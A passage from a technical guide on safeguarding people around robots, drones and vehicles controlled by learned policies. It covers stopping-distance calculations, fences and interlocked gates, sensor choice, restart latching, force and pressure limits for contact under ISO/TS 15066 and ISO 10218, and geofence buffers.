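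Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's position may explain the failure. Another possible cause is that their formula uses the fitted deceleration of 5.0 m/s² instead of the cautious value from their measurements, 4.55 m/s². At 0.5 m/s the difference hardly matters. At 2.0 m/s the lower value adds 0.04 seconds to the stop and, with a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, about 10 centimetres to the required distance. Their published sum for one of the slower trials, 2.15 metres, also includes only 0.9 of the 1.15 metres of allowances. With the full amount it would be 2.40 metres.

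The draft specification let designers use either a fixed speed for the person or the measured one. Measured speeds give shorter distances, but the person's speed can change during the interval the formula covers. In the earlier example, S would shrink to 0.53 metres for a person standing still. If a person standing 0.6 metres away then steps towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the two can meet before the robot has stopped. A fixed 1.6 m/s is safer unless the designer can show that people have no reason to approach.

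### Why the worst case sets the distance

The time taken by the same stop can vary. A safety controller reads its inputs once per program cycle. If the cycle lasts 20 milliseconds and the light curtain's signal changes just after a reading, the controller takes almost 20 milliseconds to detect the change, although the average delay is 10. Similar delays can occur at each later stage. Delays vary much more on ordinary computers and networks, because other programs and messages compete with the stop signal.

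Suppose the response time in the earlier example is usually 0.15 seconds, but one stop in a hundred takes 0.45 seconds. The average is 0.153 seconds, and using it gives a distance of 1.33 metres. In the slow stops, the robot would still be moving at about 0.8 m/s when it and the person met, even if the sensors had measured both positions exactly. If people approach a hundred times a day, this could happen about once a day. ISO therefore defines the response time of a protective device as a maximum.

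According to Pilz, designers of new machines can measure T, in which case they must use the highest of ten readings, or calculate it by adding the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine needs to stop and a tolerance. Ten readings work well for a mechanical brake whose performance varies little from one stop to the next, but they will probably miss a rare software delay. If one stop in a hundred is slow, all ten measured stops will be normal about nine times out of ten.

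NIST's 99.9% allowance has a similar weakness. It reflects how precisely the researchers knew the fitted delay, so a single late message could still exceed it. For a radio link or an ordinary computer, no number of tests can establish the maximum delay. The designer can instead add a watchdog and use its time limit in the calculation.

Adding the worst delays at every stage gives a longer distance than most stops need, because those delays rarely coincide. In DGUV's experiment, participants entered a spherical detection zone by accident less often than a box-shaped one, partly because the sphere took up less space. A zone that extends too far therefore causes more nuisance stops. Shortening the delays or improving detection is a better remedy than basing the distance on average delays, which would leave some people unprotected in normal operation.

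### What makes a stop longer

Speed has the largest effect. Doubling it doubles the distance covered during the response time and quadruples the braking distance.

A load lengthens the stop because the same braking force has to slow more mass. If a 200 kg delivery robot carries 100 kg and its brakes supply no extra force, its deceleration falls by a third. From 1.5 m/s, the braking distance rises from 0.56 to 0.84 metres. The wheels may grip better under the added weight, so the increase can be smaller, but the designer should rely on this only after testing with the actual load and floor.

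An arm's stopping distance also depends on how far the arm is extended. A joint brake applies a turning force, and a mass is harder to slow the farther it is from the joint. If nearly all the mass is at the hand, doubling the reach doubles the stopping distance at the same hand speed. At the same joint speed, the hand also moves twice as fast, so the stopping distance is eight times as long. Gravity lengthens it further when the arm is moving downwards.

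Brakes also lose force as they wear. If the brakes in the earlier example lose 30% of their force, the stopping time rises from 0.35 to 0.5 seconds and S from 1.33 to 1.64 metres. Most of the increase, 24 centimetres, is the distance the person walks in the extra 0.15 seconds. The robot itself travels only 7.5 centimetres further. A designer who measures the stop with new brakes therefore has to add an allowance for wear or specify how often to repeat the measurement.

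A learned policy may combine full extension, the heaviest load and the highest speed even if this never happened in testing, so the calculation has to assume that it will. Safety-rated limits can reduce the distance this worst case requires. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for robot cells, includes speed-limit monitoring among its safety functions. If such a limit holds the robot in the example to 0.5 m/s, whatever the policy commands, the required distance falls from 1.33 to 0.84 metres.

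## Building the boundary around a work area

After calculating the separation distance, designers choose what to put at the boundary. They can use a barrier to keep people out or a sensor that lets people through but stops the machine. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* lists fences, interlocked gates and presence-sensing devices as safeguards, and treats chains, flashing lights and signs as additions to them. A sign may keep a trained worker away, but the robot keeps moving if someone ignores the sign.

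### Fences and gates

A fixed fence has no response time because it doesn't have to detect anything. It can also hold back thrown parts, and it suits sides of the cell where nobody needs regular access.

Where the fence goes depends on how far the machine can reach. OSHA distinguishes the operating space, which the robot uses for its task, from the restricted space, which is the area that limiting devices confine it to. The restricted space includes the distance the robot travels after a limiting device triggers. If a learned policy controls the robot, the fence should enclose the whole restricted space, because the policy may command a movement that never occurred in testing. Suppose an arm can reach 1.3 metres but needs only 0.8 metres for its task. If a limiting device triggers at 0.9 metres and the arm takes another 0.1 metres to stop, the restricted space extends to 1.0 metre. Without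 the device, it extends to 1.3 metres.

A fence can add to the hazard if the arm can press someone against it. The operator who died at the die-casting company in 1984 was trapped between the robot and a steel safety pole, and OSHA lists the position of the pole among the possible causes. In another case, from an OSHA presentation, a robot completed an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. The designer should leave room for a person's body between the restricted space and the fence.

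People still have to get in to clear jams and replace tools, so most cells need a gate. An interlocked gate has a switch that triggers a protective stop when the gate opens. If the gate has no lock, it has to stand a full separation distance from the hazard. A person walks 4.8 metres in the three seconds a heavy machine takes to stop, and few factories have that much space to spare.

A locking gate removes the need for that distance. The worker presses a request button, the machine finishes its movement and stops, and the controller releases the bolt once sensors confirm standstill. Letting the machine finish also avoids interrupting an action such as pouring hot water. On many locks, a spring holds the bolt shut and electricity opens it, so the gate stays locked in a power cut. Such a gate needs a mechanical release on the inside for anyone who gets locked in.

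### Choosing a sensor

If people or parts cross the boundary often, opening a gate each time takes too long. A sensor leaves the way clear, but each type fails to detect some things.

| Device | What it detects | Delay of the device | What it can miss | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | An interrupted beam | 11 ms in the Siemens cell | A person who has already walked through | Frequent access through a fixed opening |
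| Laser scanner | An object in a flat field | 80 ms for two sweeps of 40 ms | Arms above the field, or a person behind a pallet | Irregular floor areas and mobile robots |
| Pressure mat | Weight on the floor | Starts only when the foot lands | Someone who steps over it or climbs onto the machine | A small, fixed place to stand |
| Cameras in the building | A person in a volume of space | 100 ms for three images at 30 per second, plus computing time | People in poor light or behind shelves | Large areas with several machines |

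The scanner and camera delays are examples. A scanner uses a rotating mirror to sweep a laser beam across the floor, and it often waits for a second sweep to confirm an object so that a speck of dust doesn't stop the machine. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 13 centimetres in 80 milliseconds. The scanners in the NIST test, together with their tracking software, took about three times that long.

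These devices also fail in different ways. A light curtain permits movement only while light reaches its receivers, so a broken lamp or a dirty lens stops the machine. A camera system has to recognise a person before it triggers a stop, and if it fails to, its output is the same as for an empty floor. A safety-rated camera system therefore has to test itself continuously, for example by checking that fixed marks in the room still appear in each new image. Such tests can detect a frozen picture, but they don't prove that the software will recognise a person crouching in dark overalls. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, writes that automated vehicles and industrial equipment still need better sensors and AI for low light, bad weather and objects of the same colour.

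Sensors in the building can detect a person around a corner, where a robot's own sensors have no line of sight. According to Mint, a business newspaper, Fort Robotics makes controllers and software that combine data from several sensors and give a humanoid the position and pose of people nearby. A sensible design uses the building's cameras to slow the robot early and a scanner or light curtain near the machine to stop it. If a camera message arrives late, the robot loses some working time, but the scanner or light curtain can still stop it.

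### From an open gate to a restart

Suppose a part jams in a robot cell and a worker opens an interlocked gate without a lock.

1. The gate moves away from its switch, and two separate contacts in the switch open.
2. The safety controller reads both signals. If only one contact has opened, the controller stops the robot anyway and reports a fault.
3. The controller's outputs switch off, which starts a category 0 or category 1 stop.
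4. The robot comes to rest with its brakes on.
5. The controller latches the stop, which means that it keeps the robot stopped even if the gate closes again.
6. The worker removes the part, leaves the cell and closes the gate.
7. Someone outside checks that the whole cell is empty and presses a reset button. Nobody inside the fence can reach this button.
8. The reset only makes the cell ready. The robot moves when someone gives a separate start command.

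Many controllers reset the cell when the person releases the reset button, so a button that someone has taped down can't keep resetting it. If a light curtain guards the opening, the sequence is the same, except that the beams are clear again as soon as the worker has passed through. Without the latch, the robot could then start moving with the worker beside it.

OSHA describes one such accident, in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean reflector caused the sensor to signal the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. Other deaths began with a machine standing still but ready to move. Layne mentions a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed them. Another was on top of a robot, looking for maintenance tools, when an injection-moulding machine cycled automatically.

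Running a robot with a learned policy is another reason for a manual restart. A programmed robot usually continues from the step where it stopped, so an experienced worker knows which way it will move. A learned policy responds to the current camera images, which may show an open toolbox or a part that has moved. The robot's first movement after a stop can therefore surprise even someone who has watched the task many times.

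In some cells where people and robots share the space, OSHA allows automatic restart after a monitored standstill (a category 2 stop), provided that sensors continue to detect people and can confirm that nobody remains in the space. A sensor at the entrance can't meet this condition by itself, because it detects people only as they cross it.

### A person behind the detection field

In the light-curtain cell from the previous section, the curtain has to be 968 mm from the arm, which leaves enough room for a person to stand between the two undetected. Moving the curtain further away enlarges that space.

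If a second worker arrives, finds the beams clear and presses reset, the latch has not protected the first worker. Designers can reduce this risk in several ways:

- They place the reset button where the person pressing it has a view of the whole cell, with no cabinet or pallet in the way.
- They add a scanner or pressure mat that covers the floor behind the curtain and blocks the reset while someone is there.
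- They require two resets. The last person to leave presses a button deep inside the cell, then has a few seconds to get out and press the one outside.
- They give each person who enters a key or padlock that prevents a restart until its owner returns.

A floor sensor is the best of these where it can cover every place to stand, because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering a procedure. The two-reset method requires somebody to walk through the cell, but one person can still complete it while a colleague kneels behind a machine. ISO 10218-2:2025 addresses this problem in separate clauses on preventing people from being trapped in the safeguarded space, on reset and on unexpected restart, according to the contents list published in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*.

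### Letting material through

A light curtain across a conveyor would stop the robot for every pallet. Designers solve this with muting, which deactivates the curtain during part of the robot's cycle. Two extra sensors in front of the curtain detect the pallet, and the controller ignores the curtain until the pallet has passed.

While the controller mutes the light curtain to let a pallet through, a person can walk in beside the pallet. A 1.2-metre pallet moving at 0.2 m/s takes six seconds to pass, in which time a person can walk 9.6 metres. The opening should therefore be narrow enough that the pallet fills it. The controller should also end the muting after a fixed time, perhaps seven seconds in this case, because a sensor stuck in the "pallet present" state would otherwise leave the entrance unprotected indefinitely.

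The additional sensors have to distinguish a pallet from a person. One sensor isn't enough, because a leg or a trolley can trigger it. Muting is harder to trigger by accident if the pallet must cover two sensors, some distance apart, in a set order and within a set time. The learned policy should have no way to start muting, even if it controls the conveyor. Otherwise an incorrect prediction that a pallet is coming could open the boundary.

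### Maintenance and defeated safeguards

Most of the recorded deaths where the worker's task is known happened during work outside the normal production cycle. Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, searched the US register of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. The descriptions of 24 cases include maintenance, and 12 of those workers were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

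The true numbers are probably higher, because the search relied on words such as "robot" in short accident descriptions, and some descriptions left out what the worker was doing. The share that mentioned maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the later descriptions were also more detailed, so these figures alone don't show that maintenance became more dangerous.

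Injury claims provide a broader sample but less information about fences. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims. The robot was caged in 14% of them and uncaged in 31%, and the other 55% had too little information to tell. These figures don't show how much a cage reduces the risk, because the study doesn't count how many robots in Ohio were caged. Many of the injuries would have happened even with a fence. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting parts, accounted for 21% of the claims, and the robot had no power in 19%.

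The study also classes 76% of the claims as collaborative. This category includes applications such as welding and material handling, so it can cover injuries involving conventional robots as well as robots designed to work beside people.

A fence protects a maintenance worker only if opening the gate stops the robot and nobody can restart it while the worker is inside. But the worker may need the robot moving to find a fault. If the only choices are a complete stop and full-speed production, people have a reason to bypass the interlock, for instance by taping a spare magnet to the gate switch so that the controller registers the gate as closed. OSHA also lists time pressure, from employers or workers themselves, as a source of accidents.

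Coded switches, which respond only to their own matching part, make interlocks harder to bypass. A better remedy is to give workers a legitimate way to do the work. In manual mode, OSHA limits the robot to 250 mm/s and requires an enabling device, usually a three-position switch that the worker holds. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position. It stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. At 250 mm/s, a robot that takes 0.4 seconds to stop moves at most 10 centimetres in that time. A safety-rated function should enforce this limit instead of the learned policy, which may be causing the fault that the worker is looking for.

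If the work doesn't need power, the worker should switch the power off and lock the switch. This procedure, known in US rules as lockout, would have prevented another accident that OSHA describes, in which a colleague turned on the power by mistake and the robot struck a maintenance worker's hand.

People can also defeat a scanner in software by making its detection field smaller. OSHA suggests checking for such changes by comparing the current checksum, a short number calculated from the safety settings, with the one from the last inspection. A different checksum means someone has changed a setting, even if the cell looks the same.

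Training is a weak substitute for these measures. The operator who died in 1984 had 15 years of experience, and his employer had instructed him not to enter the robot's working area while it was running. OSHA lists inadequate perimeter guarding as a possible cause, because he could enter without triggering a protective stop.

### Zones that move with the robot

A mobile robot can't take a fence with it, so its boundary is usually a scanner field that travels with the vehicle. The field has to be longer when the robot moves faster. For the delivery robot in the previous section, with a response time of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the stopping formula gives these lengths:

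| Speed | Stop zone for a stationary person | Stop zone for a person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.36 m | 1.08 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.65 m | 1.77 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.06 m | 2.58 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.60 m | 3.52 m |

The last column adds the distance the person walks before the robot stops. A designer who uses the shorter zone accepts that a person may walk into a robot that is still braking, and must show that the contact would be harmless.

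A warning zone in front of the stop zone lets the robot slow down without a full stop. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s towards someone standing still, and should slow to 0.5 m/s at a gentle 1 m/s². It travels 0.3 metres during its response time and 1.0 metre while slowing. It still needs the 0.36-metre stop zone at the lower speed, so the warning zone has to begin 1.66 metres ahead. The robot speeds up again if the person steps aside, and stops if they don't.

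The scanner usually stores several fields and switches between them according to the robot's speed. Safety-rated sensors on the wheels have to measure this speed. The learned policy's commanded speed isn't good enough, because the robot may roll down a ramp faster than commanded. If the scanner uses the 0.36-metre field while the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, the robot has only six centimetres left when it starts to brake and hits the person at 1.4 m/s. OSHA therefore advises giving any speed limit used for protection its own monitoring function.

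The field also has to follow the robot's path. In a turn, a rear corner can swing outwards into someone who was never in front of the robot. In a narrow aisle, a long or wide field reaches the shelves and causes nuisance stops. The remedy is to limit the robot's speed there so that a smaller field is enough. Shrinking the field at full speed would also prevent these stops, but it would remove the protection.

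A flat scanner field near the floor leaves another gap when the mobile robot carries an arm, because it detects a person's shins but not a hand reaching towards the gripper from the side. The designer can keep the arm folded inside the vehicle's outline while the vehicle is moving, or add sensors that cover the arm's working space.

### Sensors that workers wear

In large warehouses, mobile robots have a floor to themselves, and people enter only to repair a robot or pick up a fallen item. In 2018, Amazon introduced a vest for these workers, a belt with braces that sends out a radio signal. Robots that receive the signal slow down, stop or take another route. Before that, workers had to mark out the area they planned to enter so that the route-planning software could keep robots away from it.

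By 2019, Amazon had equipped more than 25 sites with the vest system and reported over a million activations. An activation is any response by the system to a vest, whether or not a robot would otherwise have hit someone, so the figure shows that the system was used but is weak evidence of how many injuries it prevented.

Unlike a scanner, the vest can signal a robot on the other side of a shelf because it uses radio. But if the battery is flat or someone forgets to wear the vest, the robot receives no signal, just as if nobody were there. A light curtain, by contrast, stops the machine when its signal is lost. Metal shelves also reflect radio waves, which makes precise distances harder to measure. The vest is therefore best as a second layer that slows robots early, with obstacle sensors on the robots for the final stop. A site can make the vest more dependable by unlocking the gate only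 after a receiver detects its signal.

### Humanoids behind barriers

Humanoids in factories still mostly work behind physical barriers, as older industrial robots do. Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, has put its Digit robots to work in warehouses and factories. In ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* (2025), Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, predicted that humanoids and people would work truly side by side that year. But the company's *Built for the Real World* (2026) stated that every humanoid it had deployed worked inside a cell with physical barriers. Mint describes one such site, an auto-parts factory where the robots work in a Plexiglas cage.

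Agility Robotics had already added several protections to the robot itself. The third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot could fall if communication failed. Later, the company put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. Agility still judged that these protections could not guarantee the safety of people nearby, even though a manufacturer has a commercial interest in removing the cage.

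The size of the cage depends partly on how far the robot can reach when it falls. Digit is about 1.7 metres tall, so if it topples over, it can hit something about 1.7 metres from its feet, or further if it was walking or holding its arms out. A light curtain can detect a person at that distance but can't stop a falling robot, so the designer needs either enough empty floor or a panel that withstands the impact.

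Agility wants its fifth-generation robot to work outside a cage. The robot would detect people with safety functions on its onboard computer and keep a safe distance from them, so its boundary would move with it, like a mobile robot's scanner field. Rocking Robots' *Humanoids beyond the hype* reports that the company planned to release this robot in North America by the end of 2026. People and robots would share an area but would not work on the same task at the same time. This aim is more modest than Johnson's prediction and more plausible, since the robot only has to stay away from people. It still needs to detect people reliably on every side and keep a zone around it large enough that it won't hit anyone if it falls. Mint reports that an ISO panel working on the stability of such robots expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

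## Limiting injury when people and robots touch

Some robots share a bench with a person, so no fence or scanner field can keep them apart. The engineer has to make sure that a touch doesn't injure anyone. The method for doing this, which robot standards call power and force limiting, keeps the force and pressure on the body below set limits. Those limits have to hold even if a learned policy steers the arm straight at someone.

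Most systems that use this method are designed as if contact were always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when everyone is far away, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). Some designs therefore use speed and separation monitoring while people are far away and apply the contact limits only when someone comes close.

### Brief impact and clamping

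When a robot arm bumps a person's shoulder, it pushes the shoulder away, and the force rises and falls within a fraction of a second. If the arm presses a hand against a table, the hand can't move away and the force lasts as long as the motors push. The standards call the brief impact transient contact and the clamping quasi-static contact. The permitted force is higher for transient contact because tissue tolerates short loads better, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the contact limits.

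DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists the force limits that ISO adopted in ISO/TS 15066. It also gives the stiffness of each body part, meaning the force needed to compress it by one millimetre.

| Body part | Clamping | Brief impact | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm |
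| Face | 65 N | No higher limit | 75 N/mm |

A robot has to meet separate limits on force and pressure. A clamping force of 140 N on the breastbone is within the force limit. Spread over 4 cm², it produces 35 N/cm², well below the pressure limit of 120 N/cm², but over 1 cm² it produces 140 N/cm², which exceeds that limit.

DGUV wants workplaces laid out so that the robot cannot touch a person's head. If a learned policy controls the arm, a safety-rated position limit has to keep the arm below head height.

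The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted the force and pressure limits unchanged, according to Zanella and colleagues. ISO put them in an informative annex, so they are guidance, and added another annex on how to validate a design against them. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU listed the standard as harmonised under its Machinery Directive in September 2026. A manufacturer who follows it can therefore presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

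### From force to speed

A force limit doesn't directly tell an engineer how fast the robot may move. ISO/TS 15066 links the two with a simple model of a collision:

v = F/√(μk), with μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)⁻¹

- v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, in metres per second.
- F is the force limit for the body part, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre.
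- m_H is the effective mass of the body part, in kilograms.
- m_R is the effective mass of the robot, in kilograms.
- μ (the Greek letter mu) is the reduced mass, which combines the two effective masses.

The effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the robot, the specification uses the mass of the load plus half the mass of the moving parts.

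The model treats the body part as a spring between two masses. When the robot touches the person, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. The force is highest at that moment, when the spring has absorbed an energy of ½μv². A spring under a force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). Setting these two energies equal gives the formula.

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a person's chest, and the effective mass of the body behind it is 40 kg.

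1. The reduced mass μ is 1/(1/40 + 1/10) = 8 kg.
2. The stiffness k is 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, so √(μk) is about 447.
3. With F at 280 N, v is 280/447, or about 0.63 m/s.

At this speed the chest compresses by about 11 millimetres. If the person stands with their back to a wall, their body can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 10 kg, and the speed falls to 0.56 m/s.

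The difference is much larger for a light body part. The same robot may hit a free forearm at 1.24 m/s, but only at 0.51 m/s if the forearm is lying on a table. The 0.51 m/s figure is correct only if the 320 N limit applies to the first moment of clamping. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how people interpret the specification, found that the definitions leave this open, because an engineer can classify a contact by whether the person can recoil or by the phase of the force. If the clamping limit of 160 N applies from the start, the permitted speed is 0.25 m/s. DGUV allows a short peak up to 320 N, but 0.25 m/s is the safer choice where a hand or arm often lies on the table.

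The rule for the robot's mass is also rough. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule was often too cautious but missed hazards in certain arm positions. As in the stopping calculation, the engineer should assume the worst case, which is the highest effective mass the arm can have.

### Detecting a contact

The formula covers the energy of the collision, but not the force from motors that keep pushing afterwards. To limit that force, the robot has to detect the contact, usually from the torque (turning force) in its joints.

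1. The controller estimates the torque each joint should need. It uses the measured position, speed and acceleration, the mass of the arm and its load, and friction.
2. It measures the actual torque with a sensor in the joint or estimates it from the motor current. Early systems used the current, which is cheaper but makes light contacts harder to separate from friction in the gears.
3. It subtracts the expected torque from the measured torque and compares the difference with a threshold.
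4. If the difference exceeds the threshold, the robot stops or yields.

Suppose a joint's torque threshold is 10 N·m. A push at the hand, 0.6 metres from the joint, triggers a reaction at about 17 N, but a push 0.1 metres from the joint has to reach 100 N. Other joints may detect the second push sooner, but the engineer still has to check contacts along the whole arm.

A learned policy makes the first step harder because it may pick up an object whose weight has not been entered in the controller. An unexpected 2 kg load at the hand adds almost 12 N·m of torque, enough to cause a nuisance stop. Raising the threshold to 25 N·m prevents this, but the robot then detects a push at the hand only when the force reaches 42 N. It is better for the robot to weigh each object after grasping it, while the arm moves slowly, and update the expected torque.

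If the robot has clamped someone, it should yield instead of locking its brakes. In the model, a hand under 140 N compresses by less than 2 millimetres, so backing away by a few millimetres releases it. DGUV expects force, speed and position monitoring to reach performance level d. It also doesn't let contact measurements rely on limits that aren't safety functions, so even if a policy has learned to move gently near people, the engineer still has to measure at the highest speed the safety functions allow.

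### Why the first peak comes too soon

In the chest example, the force peaks after (π/2)·√(μ/k), or 28 milliseconds. The robot in NIST's separation tests took 113 milliseconds just to react to a stop signal.

Even a robot that reacts very quickly can do little to reduce the first peak in contact force. If it detects the contact at 50 N, after 3 milliseconds, and begins to brake 10 milliseconds later, the force has already reached about 190 N. Braking at 5 m/s², the robot slows by only 0.07 m/s in the 15 milliseconds left before the peak.

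The energy of the first impact therefore has to be low enough before contact. Limiting speed is the main way to achieve this, since peak force rises in proportion to speed. Padding and lower mass allow a higher speed for the same peak force of 280 N, as these variations on the chest example show.

| Design | Highest speed | Time to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with an effective mass of 10 kg | 0.63 m/s | 28 ms |
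| Effective mass of 20 kg | 0.48 m/s | 36 ms |
| Effective mass of 5 kg | 0.84 m/s | 21 ms |
| 10 kg, with padding as soft as the chest | 0.89 m/s | 40 ms |

The padding has to be thick enough to compress by 11 millimetres without becoming hard. It also spreads the force over a larger area. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, but only as long as the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. DGUV keeps the force limit for padded robots too, because a broad, soft impact can still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over.

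Detection matters more for clamping, where the force keeps rising as the arm advances. If the motors keep driving the arm at only 5 cm/s for 0.1 seconds after it pins a hand, the arm compresses the hand by 5 millimetres. With the stiffness given in the table, this produces a force of 375 N, far above the limit for either kind of contact. A faster reaction reduces the injury, and so does a motor too weak to produce that force.

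ISO's 2025 standard for robots has a class for machines that are weak by design. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists its limits as at most 10 kg of moving mass, a speed of 250 mm/s and a force of 50 N. The robot must be physically unable to exceed them, so its classification doesn't depend on software. Building in these limits is the most dependable protection against a bad command, although it rules out most useful loads.

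### Are the limits low enough?

The evidence behind the limits is thin. DGUV took the force limits from a review of 180 publications. According to a later DGUV report, no experiments with people had verified those limits. The pressure limits come from tests on 100 people, who reported when the pressure became painful.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested 112 people for *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. They pressed a rod slowly against the body to imitate clamping and swung a pendulum at it to imitate an impact. The pendulum weighed 6.5 or 16.5 kg, and its speed rose in small steps until the person reported slight pain. With a blunt, foam-covered tip, the average peak force at that point was 91 N on the breastbone, 146 N on the forearm muscle and 283 N on the palm. Nobody was injured.

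From these results they proposed palm limits of 150 N for clamping and 330 N for impact, slightly above the current values. Their proposed breastbone limits, 80 N for clamping and 110 N for impact, are far below the current 140 N and 280 N. The 110 N limit would lower the permitted speed in the chest example from 0.63 to 0.25 m/s.

The proposed limits correspond to the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the workers in the model would still feel slight pain at or below them. The model's parameters also imply that one woman in ten would start to feel pain from an impact on the breastbone at about 30 N, although only 20 people took that test.

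The main reply is that slight pain is not an injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that causes pain. For the breastbone that would be around 330 N, so contact at the current limit of 280 N will probably hurt a healthy adult without injuring them. But the margin is small and the factor of three is uncertain, so the lower speed is worth the lost time where a robot is likely to hit someone's chest.

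ISO doesn't treat the question as settled either. ISO/TS 15066, published as *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), states that its values will probably change, and DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a successor on contact limits, on which work began in June 2025. A separate ISO draft report on machinery in general proposed limits of only 44 N for repeated impacts and 120 N for impacts that a person experiences at most once a day. The draft went back to the committee, so engineers can't yet treat these figures as agreed limits.

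### Sharp tools

A blade can cut with a force too small for any torque threshold to detect. An edge 1 cm long and 0.1 mm wide has an area of 0.01 cm², so a push of 10 N produces 1,000 N/cm². That is above the highest clamping limit for any point on the hand, which is 300 N/cm².

In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable. It isn't under the contact limits, unless a cover keeps the blade away from people. Without a cover, the robot needs a fence or enough distance to stop before it touches anyone.

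A robot running a learned policy may also pick up a knife or a broken glass that the engineer never planned for. If the workplace can't be kept free of sharp objects, the robot should treat every unidentified object as sharp and stop before a person comes within reach.

### Children, frail people and robots at home

The limits cover healthy adults at work. Behrens and colleagues accepted only participants aged 16 to 67 and excluded anyone whose medical condition could cause complications. ISO 10218-2 is written for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, ISO/TS 15066 doesn't apply to robots outside industry, and DGUV excludes household robots.

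An engineer can't adapt the formula to a child by changing only the mass. If m_H falls from 40 to 15 kg, the permitted speed rises from 0.63 to 0.72 m/s, because a lighter body moves away more easily. But the child's chest may tolerate much less than 280 N. Height also matters, because a toddler's face can be level with an adult's thigh, and the brief-impact limit for the thigh is 440 N, almost seven times the limit for the face.

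Heavy robots increase the risk of injury. If a 60 kg household robot rolls into an adult's chest at 1 m/s with its full mass, the model gives a peak force of about 775 N, or more than 1,200 N if the person is against a wall. The model also leaves out what happens after the impact, such as a frail person losing their balance or the robot falling on someone.

ISO notes that the same principles can be useful outside industry, and low mass, low speed and soft surfaces protect everyone to some degree. A light, weak arm could reasonably rely on these measures at home, with contact limits well below those for workers. A heavy robot should stop before it reaches a person and use the contact limits only as a backup, because nobody has established a safe impact force for the children and frail people it may meet.

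## Keeping vehicles and drones inside a permitted area

No contact limit makes it safe for a fast drone or a loaded mine truck to hit someone, and both often work in areas too large to fence. Engineers can instead set a geofence, a coordinate-defined boundary that the machine must not cross. A geofence limits where a learned policy can take the machine, but it doesn't protect people already inside the permitted area.

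### How a geofence works

NASA researchers split the task into loading the limits, navigating within them, identifying an impending violation and acting to avoid it (Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, in *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*). On a drone, the sequence could run like this:

1. Before take-off, the operator loads the boundary as a list of corner coordinates, with a maximum altitude.
2. In flight, a satellite receiver estimates the drone's position and speed several times a second.
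3. A computer predicts where the drone would come to rest if it began to stop now.
4. If that point is too close to the boundary, the drone brakes, turns or lands.

A system that only checks whether the drone is inside the boundary, without predicting where it will go, reacts after the drone has left. A drone that leaves its permitted area can travel far. Hayhurst and colleagues cite one that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona and ended up at Bergen Peak in Colorado, roughly 1,000 kilometres away.

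What happens at the boundary depends on which part of the system has the authority to act.

| Arrangement | Action at the boundary | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the operator | An app shows a warning | Nobody is watching, or the pilot flies on |
| Refusal by the main computer | The flight computer rejects the command to cross | A fault in the flight computer |
| Enforcement by an independent unit | A separate computer stops the drone or ends the flight | A wrong map, or a position error that affects both computers |

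A drone steered by a learned policy may have nobody watching the app, so warnings alone are not a safeguard. The flight computer can block a bad command from the policy, provided the policy can't edit the boundary or unlock a restricted zone. If the flight computer itself fails, only an independent unit still works.

### The buffer inside the boundary

A drone has to begin its stop before it reaches the boundary. The stopping-distance formula gives the length of this buffer, with the position error as the margin. A drone that flies straight towards the boundary at 15 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² needs a buffer of about 36 m plus the position error.

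- Before it brakes, it covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres.
- While braking, it covers 15²/(2 × 4) = 28.1 metres.
- Its true position may be 5 metres closer to the boundary than the receiver indicates.

The buffer is therefore 40.6 metres. If the learned policy is accelerating the drone at 4 m/s² when the response time begins, the drone reaches 17 m/s before it brakes and needs a 49-metre buffer. A separate speed limit prevents the drone from reaching that speed.

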